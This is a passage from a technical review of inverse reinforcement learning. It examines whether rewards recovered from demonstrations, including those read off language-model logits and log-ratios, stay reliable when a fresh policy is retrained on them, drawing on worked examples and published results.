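| SR-Reward | Lower close to the data, extrapolated further away | Too low nearby, unpredictable far away |
| LFIRL | Q-value lower by a margin near expert actions, then clipped extrapolation | Too low nearby, unpredictable far away |

Suppose an expert always takes a 20-step route to a goal, but an action the expert never tried starts a 5-step shortcut. If the true reward is −1 per step, the shortcut is better because it is 15 steps shorter. With SQIL's fixed rewards, γ = 0.99 and a negligible entropy bonus, the expert's route has a return of 18.2 and the shortcut has a return of 0, so a new policy trained on these rewards takes the longer route. LS-IQ's ideal rewards of 1 and −1 favour the longer route even more strongly. If the learner starts using the shortcut during training,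 its visits there outnumber the expert's and the reward there falls.

CSIL also discourages the shortcut, because the clone has learned to avoid the shortcut's first action. CLARE might increase the reward for the shortcut if its additional data include it, but it could also increase the reward for a dead end in those data. With SR-Reward or LFIRL, the outcome depends on how different the action is from the expert's. A slightly better grip on an object would receive a lower reward, while a completely different grip could receive almost any reward.

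An agent that misses the shortcut takes 15 more steps but still does as well as the expert. The error is more serious when the agent needs an unseen action to recover. Suppose something pushes it off the route, and it needs 12 unfamiliar steps to get back and 10 familiar ones to finish. It could also crash, and every end state is worth 0. If unfamiliar steps earn −1 and familiar ones +1, returning is worth −2.9 and crashing immediately is worth −1, so the agent crashes. If unfamiliar steps earn 0, returning is worth 8.5 and crashing is worth 0, so it returns. LS-IQ's treatment of end states also makes the agent return, because a crash is then worth −100.

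## Can the fresh policy be kept where the reward is reliable?

Retraining can also restrict the policy and leave the recovered reward unchanged. Reward errors matter only in proportion to how often a policy visits the places where they occur, so a fresh policy that stays near the demonstrations should encounter few of them. Most experiments with such restrictions kept updating the reward throughout training, so they show how well a restriction guides a policy but not whether it makes a frozen reward safe to use.

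### A spurious reward in a tree

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a binary tree. An agent starts at the top and goes left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf. The true reward is 1 at the leftmost leaf and 0 everywhere else, and the expert always goes left. Suppose the learned reward also puts 1 on some other leaf by mistake. The learner gets no reward before it reaches a leaf, so it may have to try every path to find any, and a tree with 20 levels has more than a million paths.

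Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, with k actions and T steps, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of k^T interactions just to get within half of the best possible return.

While the reward is still being learned, the next update can remove the spurious leaf, though it may create another and restart the search. Retraining involves only one search, but the reward is now fixed, so the error remains. A fresh policy that finds the spurious leaf first earns as much recovered reward as the expert, so it gains nothing by leaving, even though its true return is zero.

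A reward computed from a soft Q-function includes the learned policy's log-probability, so it gives feedback from the first decision and makes blind search less likely. The spurious leaf is therefore the more relevant part of the example here.

### Expert states and expert transitions

Starting training episodes in states from the demonstrations can shorten the search. The learner can begin at the expert's last decision and work backward one decision at a time. In the 20-level tree, trying two actions at each of 20 states would take 40 trials, and the learner would probably never reach a spurious leaf far from the expert's path. Swamy and colleagues proved that this approach needs only a polynomial number of interactions at each stage.

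A drawback of training only from expert states is that the policy may not learn how to recover from a mistake. Its loss can grow with the square of the episode length, so Swamy and colleagues also mixed expert starts with ordinary ones. They tested their method on simulated robot tasks with occasional random actions and on two ant mazes without them. It did better than both behavioural cloning and a strong adversarial baseline in four of the five environments. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers learners that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, as would often be true of a robot with a different body, and finds that they do better when training also starts from states outside the expert's.

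Many real robots cannot start in arbitrary states, such as halfway through a backflip. It is easier to put expert transitions in the replay buffer, labelled with the current reward. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) does this and also uses the expert's next action when estimating values, so that a weak actor does not lower the estimates. Its learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.1 times as fast on Half-Cheetah, 2.6 times on Ant, 3.4 times on Walker and 18 times on Hopper.

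Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why mixing in expert data can be enough. The reward keeps changing to expose differences between the learner and the expert, and the learner only has to match the expert's score on average, not find the best policy for each candidate reward. This argument fails for a frozen reward, because a policy that goes to the spurious leaf matches the expert's score exactly.

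Starting episodes from expert states or training on expert transitions does not change which policy is optimal under the recovered reward. In the example with states S, G and X, every episode already starts in the only state where the expert makes a choice. If an error in retraining makes going left more valuable than going right, a learner that tries both will still go left.

### Starting from a clone and staying near it

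Starting from a cloned policy avoids much of the early random behaviour. In adversarial imitation learning, however, researchers have repeatedly found that the clone gets worse early in training and the advantage mostly disappears. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the reward model, which still starts out random and misleads the policy, even though cloning has reduced the policy's initial error.

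One remedy is to initialise the reward as well as the policy, using the cloned policy's log-probabilities, and then keep updating the reward online. This method has a better proven performance bound and outperformed other adversarial methods in experiments. A soft-Q reward already contains such a log-probability term, but it isn't updated while a new policy is retrained on it.

A penalty for diverging from the clone does change the optimal policy. If the penalty replaces the entropy bonus and has weight β, the best action probabilities are proportional to

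clone's probability × exp( value / β )

In the earlier case where retraining wrongly ended the episode at X, going left was worth 6 and going right was worth 1. The fresh policy therefore went left 99% of the time, while the clone did so 2% of the time. With penalty weights of 1, 2 and 5, the fresh policy went left 73%, 18% and 5% of the time. The right weight depends on the size of the reward errors, which demonstrations alone are not enough to determine.

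The theory for such penalties is encouraging when the reward can still be updated. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a divergence penalty with a squared reward penalty on expert and learner data, as in LS-IQ. They proved that the error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations and online episodes instead of four times as many. The result applies to the penalised objective, not directly to the true return. They also point out that a squared penalty limits the size of the reward without making it smooth, so the reward can still change abruptly just outside the data.

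The clone itself can also be poor. Ren and colleagues warn that the penalty can make a policy average over different ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone that outputs a single average direction would steer into the obstacle. In states far from the demonstrations, the clone extrapolates, as the reward does.

### Pessimistic learners

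Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning discourages the policy from taking actions that the data do not support, for example by assigning them low values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism lets the learner compete with any single policy that the data cover well, such as the expert's policy when the data are demonstrations. Without pessimism, the guarantees require data that cover every policy the learner might consider.

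Wu and colleagues used pessimistic algorithms to train the policy inside inverse reinforcement learning. In the tree, the demonstrations never go right, so a pessimistic learner gives that action the lowest possible value, which is −100 if rewards are at least −1 and γ is 0.99. It then goes left without exploring the rest of the tree. Unlike the conservative rewards described earlier, this method lowers the new learner's value estimates and leaves the reward unchanged.

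The experiment compared four pessimistic algorithms with soft actor-critic, which also had expert data in its replay buffer. The table gives the number of training iterations before the policy held 90% of expert performance for five iterations in a row.

| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft actor-critic | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
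| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The pessimistic algorithms were faster in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although AWAC's lead on Hopper is well within the noise. In a small maze with a simulated four-legged robot, CQL reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for behavioural cloning and 21% for soft actor-critic. When random actions replaced 1% of the policy's choices on Half-Cheetah, CQL reached 107%, soft actor-critic 100% and cloning 78%.

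CQL could recover from mistakes in these tests because its data included the learner's own past behaviour, so the region that counted as familiar grew during training. With a frozen reward, the policy would be exposed to more errors each time that region grew. Wu and colleagues also used rewards that depended only on the state, unlike the usual reward from IQ-Learn.

Ren and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wu's, prefer mixed data to explicit pessimism, which they call brittle in practice. In a larger ant maze, however, their simplest mixed-data method did worse than behavioural cloning, and it beat cloning only when episodes could start from expert states. A version that started episodes from expert states inside a learned dynamics model performed equally well with about a tenth of the interaction.

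### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimistic algorithms can sometimes learn good policies almost regardless of the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on recorded data from simulated robots. For many agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several Hopper and Walker data sets, two provably pessimistic algorithms still learned good policies, which sometimes beat those trained on the true reward.

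Their explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner solves a constrained problem. It maximises whatever reward it receives, but only among policies that are unlikely ever to leave the data. They call this tendency a survival instinct. It leads to good behaviour under two conditions:

- The data cover the states and actions that an optimal policy visits.
- Among policies that stay within the data, those that score well on the wrong reward are also nearly optimal for the true one. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias.

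Demonstrations from a deterministic optimal expert meet both conditions for any reward, because the only way to stay within the data is to copy the expert. Bad data can also meet them, as in one of Li and colleagues' grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a key without touching lava. Recording stopped whenever an agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The longest recordings therefore ended at the key, and a pessimistic learner found it with all three wrong rewards, whereas behavioural cloning failed. Hopper data have a similar bias because an episode ends when the robot falls.

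The effect was weaker where the data contained several ways to survive. On Hopper and Walker data from a mixture of policies, wrong rewards generally did worse than the true reward. On the Half-Cheetah data sets without expert behaviour, where every episode has the same length, wrong rewards did no better than imitation in most cases. Li and colleagues note that the bias can disappear if a random expert occasionally takes very bad actions. A softmax expert will take such actions given enough data, but with only a few dozen demonstrations the reward would matter less.

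### Testing a reward with a restricted policy

A pessimistic learner may succeed with a recovered reward because of the data rather than the reward. In the example with S, G and X, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9. A pessimistic learner values the untried left action at −10, so it goes right whether the reward for going right is 1, 0 or −1. This test therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its negative. Training an unrestricted policy would reveal the difference, because a policy trained on the negative of the recovered reward from the V(X) = 0 row would go left almost every time.

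Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had already found this weakness in common tests. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they replaced every reward with zero or with the data set's average and trained policies offline. The table shows true returns for some of their tasks, with a random policy's score for comparison.

| Data set | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
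| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Maze, U-shaped | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

If a recovered reward had matched the true one on the Hopper or Half-Cheetah data, that would have been weak evidence of its quality, since a constant reward does about as well. Shin and colleagues kept only the 5 of 17 tasks where uninformative rewards lost at least 20% of the achievable improvement. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced new data so that scores would reflect the quality of the learned reward.

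Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. They also measure data bias by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst return from a wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong reward gives 80, the bias is 5. The closer a wrong reward comes to the best return, the weaker a good score is as evidence about the recovered reward. Scherer and colleagues' constant-reward agent was roughly a control of this kind.

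A strong starting policy can be equally misleading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, on random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is the training algorithm, earlier exposure to the test problems or the model's existing ability. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of one model trained on the same responses with the same random rewards but had different outcomes, so the difference must come from the learner. A retraining test that starts from a clone needs the same caution, because the clone may perform well before it receives any reward.

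An unrestricted fresh policy is a harder test of the reward because training can exploit reward errors in any state the policy can reach. Yue and colleagues' online retraining with CLARE's reward was closer to this test than an offline run would have been. A failure, such as LFIRL's in the larger mazes, is harder to interpret unless another policy is trained on the true reward for comparison.

### What the restriction gives up

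A policy that must stay within expert data gains little from a reward. If the expert is deterministic, the policy can do no better than copy the expert, which behavioural cloning attempts without a reward. The restriction also rules out shortcuts the expert never took and makes it harder to use the reward on a new robot or under changed dynamics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be the wrong approach when the learner cannot follow the expert's path and has to reach the same goal another way.

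More varied data make the reward useful again. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a pole attached, in which the pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps. They learned a reward from comparisons between short clips, then trained a policy offline that balanced the pole for 111 steps. The policy could combine pieces of behaviour from different episodes, using only the reward to choose among them. But wider coverage also gives a policy more ways to exploit a bad reward, and Li and colleagues found that it makes a learner more sensitive to errors in the reward.

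## Does the same problem arise for rewards read off language models?

Yes, although the error from estimating the next state disappears. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can treat this as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. Because the next state is known exactly, computing a reward requires neither sampling nor a model of the dynamics. But training text covers only a tiny share of possible prompts and continuations, and the rewards for the rest still come from extrapolation.

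### Logits as soft Q-values

To choose a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A soft Q-function determines its policy in the same way. If the logits stand in for Q-values and the discount factor is 1, the recovered reward is

r(s,a) = logit(s,a) − V(s′)

where V(s′) is the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next position, or 0 once the text has ended.

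*From r to Q* (2024) proved that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one in this setting. Because texts have a finite length, its proof can work backwards from the final token and doesn't need the discount factor below 1 that the general proof required. The retraining identity holds here for the same reason.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) applies offline IQ-Learn to text, where the method's behavioural-cloning term is the ordinary next-token loss.

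Ordinary language-model training leaves out IQ-Learn's squared penalty, so nothing sets the free number in each state, which here is a constant added to all the logits at a position. Next-token prediction and inverse reinforcement learning have the same set of optimal solutions, and *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes from this that a model's logits are its soft Q-function. But that set includes the logits shifted by any constant at each position, so it does not single out one reward.

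When the rewards are summed over a complete response, every value except V of the prompt cancels, so the total is the response's log-probability plus V of the prompt. The arbitrary levels therefore don't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but they do affect comparisons across prompts. This may reconcile two results that seem to conflict.

Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the rank correlation between total reward and task score across whole validation sets. For ordinary training, the correlations were all between −0.05 and 0.04. For IQ-Learn with the penalty and 10% of its data from the model's own outputs, they reached 0.65 on summarisation, 0.43 on translation and 0.17 on school mathematics. The researchers did not train a new policy on these rewards.

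*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used plain logits to choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. This reward was right 70.2% of the time on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained for the purpose. Its accuracy was high on chat (84.7%) but close to chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). The logits came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had also trained on preferences, so the result does not isolate what a model learns from demonstrations.

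### Mistakes that stay in the text

A robot that leaves the expert's route can sometimes return to it. A language model normally cannot delete a wrong token, so every later state contains it. Wulfmeier and colleagues say this is why training on the model's own outputs improved task scores only slightly, although it made the outputs much more varied.

The training data also covers few of the possible states, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each prompt has 10 billion two-token continuations. Nearly every state a learner reaches is therefore new, and the accuracy of its reward depends on how well the network generalises from similar text. A language model pretrained on huge amounts of text generalises far better than a Q-network trained on a few dozen robot demonstrations, but reinforcement learning still pushes the learner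 towards states where that generalisation fails.

### Training a model on its own reward

Li, Xu and colleagues also used the recovered reward for training. They froze a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, computed rewards from its logits, and used them to train another copy of the model on mathematics problems. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 on Minerva.

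The policy started as an exact copy of the model that supplied the reward. With the matching entropy bonus and no discounting, it would already have been optimal, so any change must come from a departure from exact retraining.

Li, Xu and colleagues define the new policy as the one that maximises the recovered reward with no entropy bonus. This policy always produces the response to which the original model assigns the highest probability. They prove that its loss of true reward grows at most in proportion to the response length H, while their bound for the original model grows with H². Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the new policy is better than the original model.

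The comparison also assumes that the expert values entropy, but its score leaves entropy out. If the score includes entropy, the original model's loss is the expected sum of its per-token divergences from the expert. Each divergence is at most ε, the largest error in any token's log-probability, so the bound on this loss is also proportional to H. Coverage matters because ε is the largest error over every possible text, including text unlike the training data.

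Li, Xu and colleagues argue that a second round of training would not improve the policy, because the policy from the first round is already optimal for the reward read off it. If training includes the entropy bonus, the first round cannot improve the policy either, for the same reason.

The experiment penalised the policy, with a weight of 0.01, for diverging from a reference model. If the reference was the starting model, as is usual, the optimal policy without discounting would give each response a probability proportional to the 101st power of its original probability. A response that was 10% more probable than another would become about 15,000 times as probable. Training stopped far short of this optimum, but it pushed the model towards responses that were already probable.

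In another departure, Li, Xu and colleagues discounted the reward by a further factor of 0.95 at each successive token, so the first 60 tokens carried 95% of the total weight. Changing the discount factor also left a discounted term of −0.05V(s) at every position after the first, so the training reward depended partly on the undetermined logit levels.

The improvement is hard to attribute to the reward, because random rewards also raised this model's mathematics score in the experiment described earlier. Li, Xu and colleagues compared their trained model only with the original, not with a model trained on random rewards. In their sample response, the original model drifted from its solution into Python code and the trained model did not, so some of the gain may come from tidier output.

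Longer training can undo such gains. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, and finds that training on them sharpens the model's initial distribution, with performance improving early and collapsing later. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) likewise finds that accuracy eventually collapsed with every unsupervised reward it tested. Successful runs were stopped at their best validation accuracy, which can't be done without correct answers. Llama3.1-8B, the weakest model at reasoning in that study, got worse from the start with all these rewards. Both papers cover more than soft-Q rewards, but they support the view that the starting model determines much of the result.

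### Rewarding the difference between two models

A log-probability is never positive, so rewarding it directly favours short responses. Several methods therefore subtract the log-probability under a reference model:

r(s,a) = log π_tuned(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)

This is the form used in coherent soft imitation learning, with a language model as the prior.

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models on demonstrations and used the pretrained versions as references. They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the fine-tuned models further on this reward, with prompts from a different data set. The table gives scores before and after this second stage.

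| Test | Mistral-7B, before | After | Llama 3 8B, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 42.5 | 47.6 | 28.4 | 41.5 |
| Graduate-level questions, with written reasoning | 23.9 | 24.3 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| Graduate-level questions, without it | 26.3 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval, adjusted for length) | 9.0 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 11.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as consistently better than fine-tuning alone, but Llama's score on graduate-level questions with written reasoning fell by 7 points. Llama's large gain in instruction following is unlikely to come just from additional PPO training on new prompts, because PPO raised the instruction-following score only to 31.1 when a reward model trained on human preferences replaced the log-ratio.

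The departure from exact retraining here is the strength and reference point of the divergence penalty. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the optimal policy when the penalty measures divergence from the reference model and the reward has weight λ:

log π* = λ log π_tuned + (1 − λ) log π_ref − constant

At λ = 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model, as the retraining identity requires. When λ is above 1, the policy moves further from the reference model in the same direction, past the fine-tuned model. If the penalty instead measures divergence from the fine-tuned model and has weight β, the same formula applies with λ = 1 + 1/β. Zhang and colleagues used weights of 0.2 and 0.5. Under this second penalty, those weights would give λ = 6 and λ = 3, so the optimum would lie well beyond the fine-tuned model.

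Optimizing the reward further makes errors in rare text more dangerous. Suppose a good response has a probability of 20% under the fine-tuned model and 10% under the reference, for a reward of 0.69. A nonsensical response has probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion, for a reward of 6.9. Neither model has learned much about text this unlikely, so the ratio is mostly extrapolation. Let β be the weight of the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy still produces the good response 800 times as often as the nonsensical one. With β = 0.2, it produces the nonsensical one about 150,000 times as often. Zhang and colleagues' very low learning rate and short training probably kept their policies far from such an optimum.

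### A half-trained model as the reference

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, took their reference from halfway through fine-tuning, so the reward favours whatever the model learned in the second half. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then continued training each fine-tuned model on the same prompts, so new prompts cannot explain their results.

GPT-4o judged the responses against those of the fine-tuned model. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

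| Model | Log-ratio to the half-trained model | Log-probability plus value terms | Log-probability alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 59.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.2 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 51.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9 | 56.0 | 48.1 |

Li, Vu and colleagues define the middle column's reward as the one given by the inverse soft Bellman operator. This is a shaped version of the reward in the last column, so exact training would give the same policy with either. The results differ by 8 to 13 points, so, as with LFIRL, training was far enough from exact for shaping to matter.

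Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they gave their reward token by token. The model wrote longer and longer responses, which they attributed to almost every token receiving a nonnegative reward. Such rewards are expected, because the log-ratio averages to a nonnegative divergence when the fine-tuned model chooses the tokens. Giving the whole sum at the final token stopped responses from getting longer. But each complete response receives the same total either way, so the change must have affected how PPO learned, not which policy was optimal. More thorough optimisation might bring the long responses back.

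In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues prove that the reward error is at most the policy's occupancy error divided by μ, which measures how strongly the reward penalty curves. However, their proof that fine-tuning is a form of IQ-Learn assumes no such penalty, so μ is 0 and the bound places no limit on the error.

Under a second guarantee, the gain in true reward is at least the gain in recovered reward minus 2H times the largest reward error on any token, where H is the response length in tokens. For a 500-token response and a largest error of 0.01, the subtracted term is 10. The largest error may also occur in text unlike any demonstration.

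### Passing the reward to a different model

Retraining is a stronger test when the learner is not a copy of the model that supplied the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues suggested training a small student model on a larger teacher's recovered reward. Researchers have since explored a related idea, on-policy distillation, in which a student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

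*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) shows that ordinary on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning with the log-ratio between the teacher and any reference model as the reward, and with equal weights on the reward and the divergence penalty. Its optimum is therefore the teacher. In the paper's experiments, giving the reward more weight improved on ordinary distillation when a smaller student learned from a larger teacher. Using the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as the reference helped further. The reward then reflects what the teacher gained from that training, without the earlier differences between teacher and student.

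The penalty can also be measured from a third model. *D²-OPD* (2026) describes one such method, Direct-OPD, and notes that the method's optimum need not lie on the line through the teacher and the teacher's reference. The reward alone therefore does not determine what the student learns.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the reward from the learner more fully. It trains Qwen3-8B using a reward computed from a smaller model, the log-ratio between Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning and the original Qwen3-4B. The optimal policy is Qwen3-8B's own distribution, tilted towards tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the smaller model. If the log-ratio is inaccurate on text that only the larger model would write, the error persists because the log-ratio is fixed during training.

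The teachers in these three papers were improved by reinforcement learning, so the papers are evidence about transferring log-ratio rewards, not about recovering them from demonstrations. None of the language-model experiments described here trained a policy from scratch either, since every learner could already write fluent text before it received any reward. A network with random weights would begin by writing strings of unrelated tokens, and the reward models would be extrapolating from the first few steps onward.

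### How the rewards generalise to unfamiliar text

The evidence from demonstrations is limited but fairly consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward was more robust when the fine-tuning data overlapped with the prompts used for reinforcement learning. They added 9,000 demonstrations on prompts from the second data set and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B again. Training on the new log-ratio then raised the instruction-following score from 31.5 to 45.4 and the school mathematics score from 47.3 to 53.2. They warn that the reward generalises less well if the pretrained model is small, the demonstrations are poor or fine-tuning overfits.

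Li, Vu and colleagues give a more detailed example. They changed one step in a correct solution to a wage problem, so that it multiplied 5 hours by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward fell sharply at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the altered solution was still close to a correct one.

The most systematic comparison uses preference data, in which people or models have marked one of two responses as better. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on the same preferences, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit kind scored a response by the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the original model assigned to it. The explicit kind added a linear output that scored the network's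 internal representation of the whole response.

The implicit models were usually less accurate than the explicit models when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses or translated them into another language. On two new subjects, mathematics and code, they did as well or better. Razin and colleagues traced the weakness to a dependence on particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a differently worded equivalent unchanged, or lower it. A log-ratio learned from demonstrations uses the same formula and could have the same weakness, but it is trained without rejected responses, so the size of the effect may differ.

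Razin and colleagues also showed that a reward can score correct answers above incorrect ones even when its own model cannot produce the correct answers. They trained a model on preferences between correct and incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model generated no correct routes. Exact retraining on this reward, with the original reference and penalty weight, would return the same model. A lower penalty weight would make correct routes more likely but also amplify any errors in the reward.
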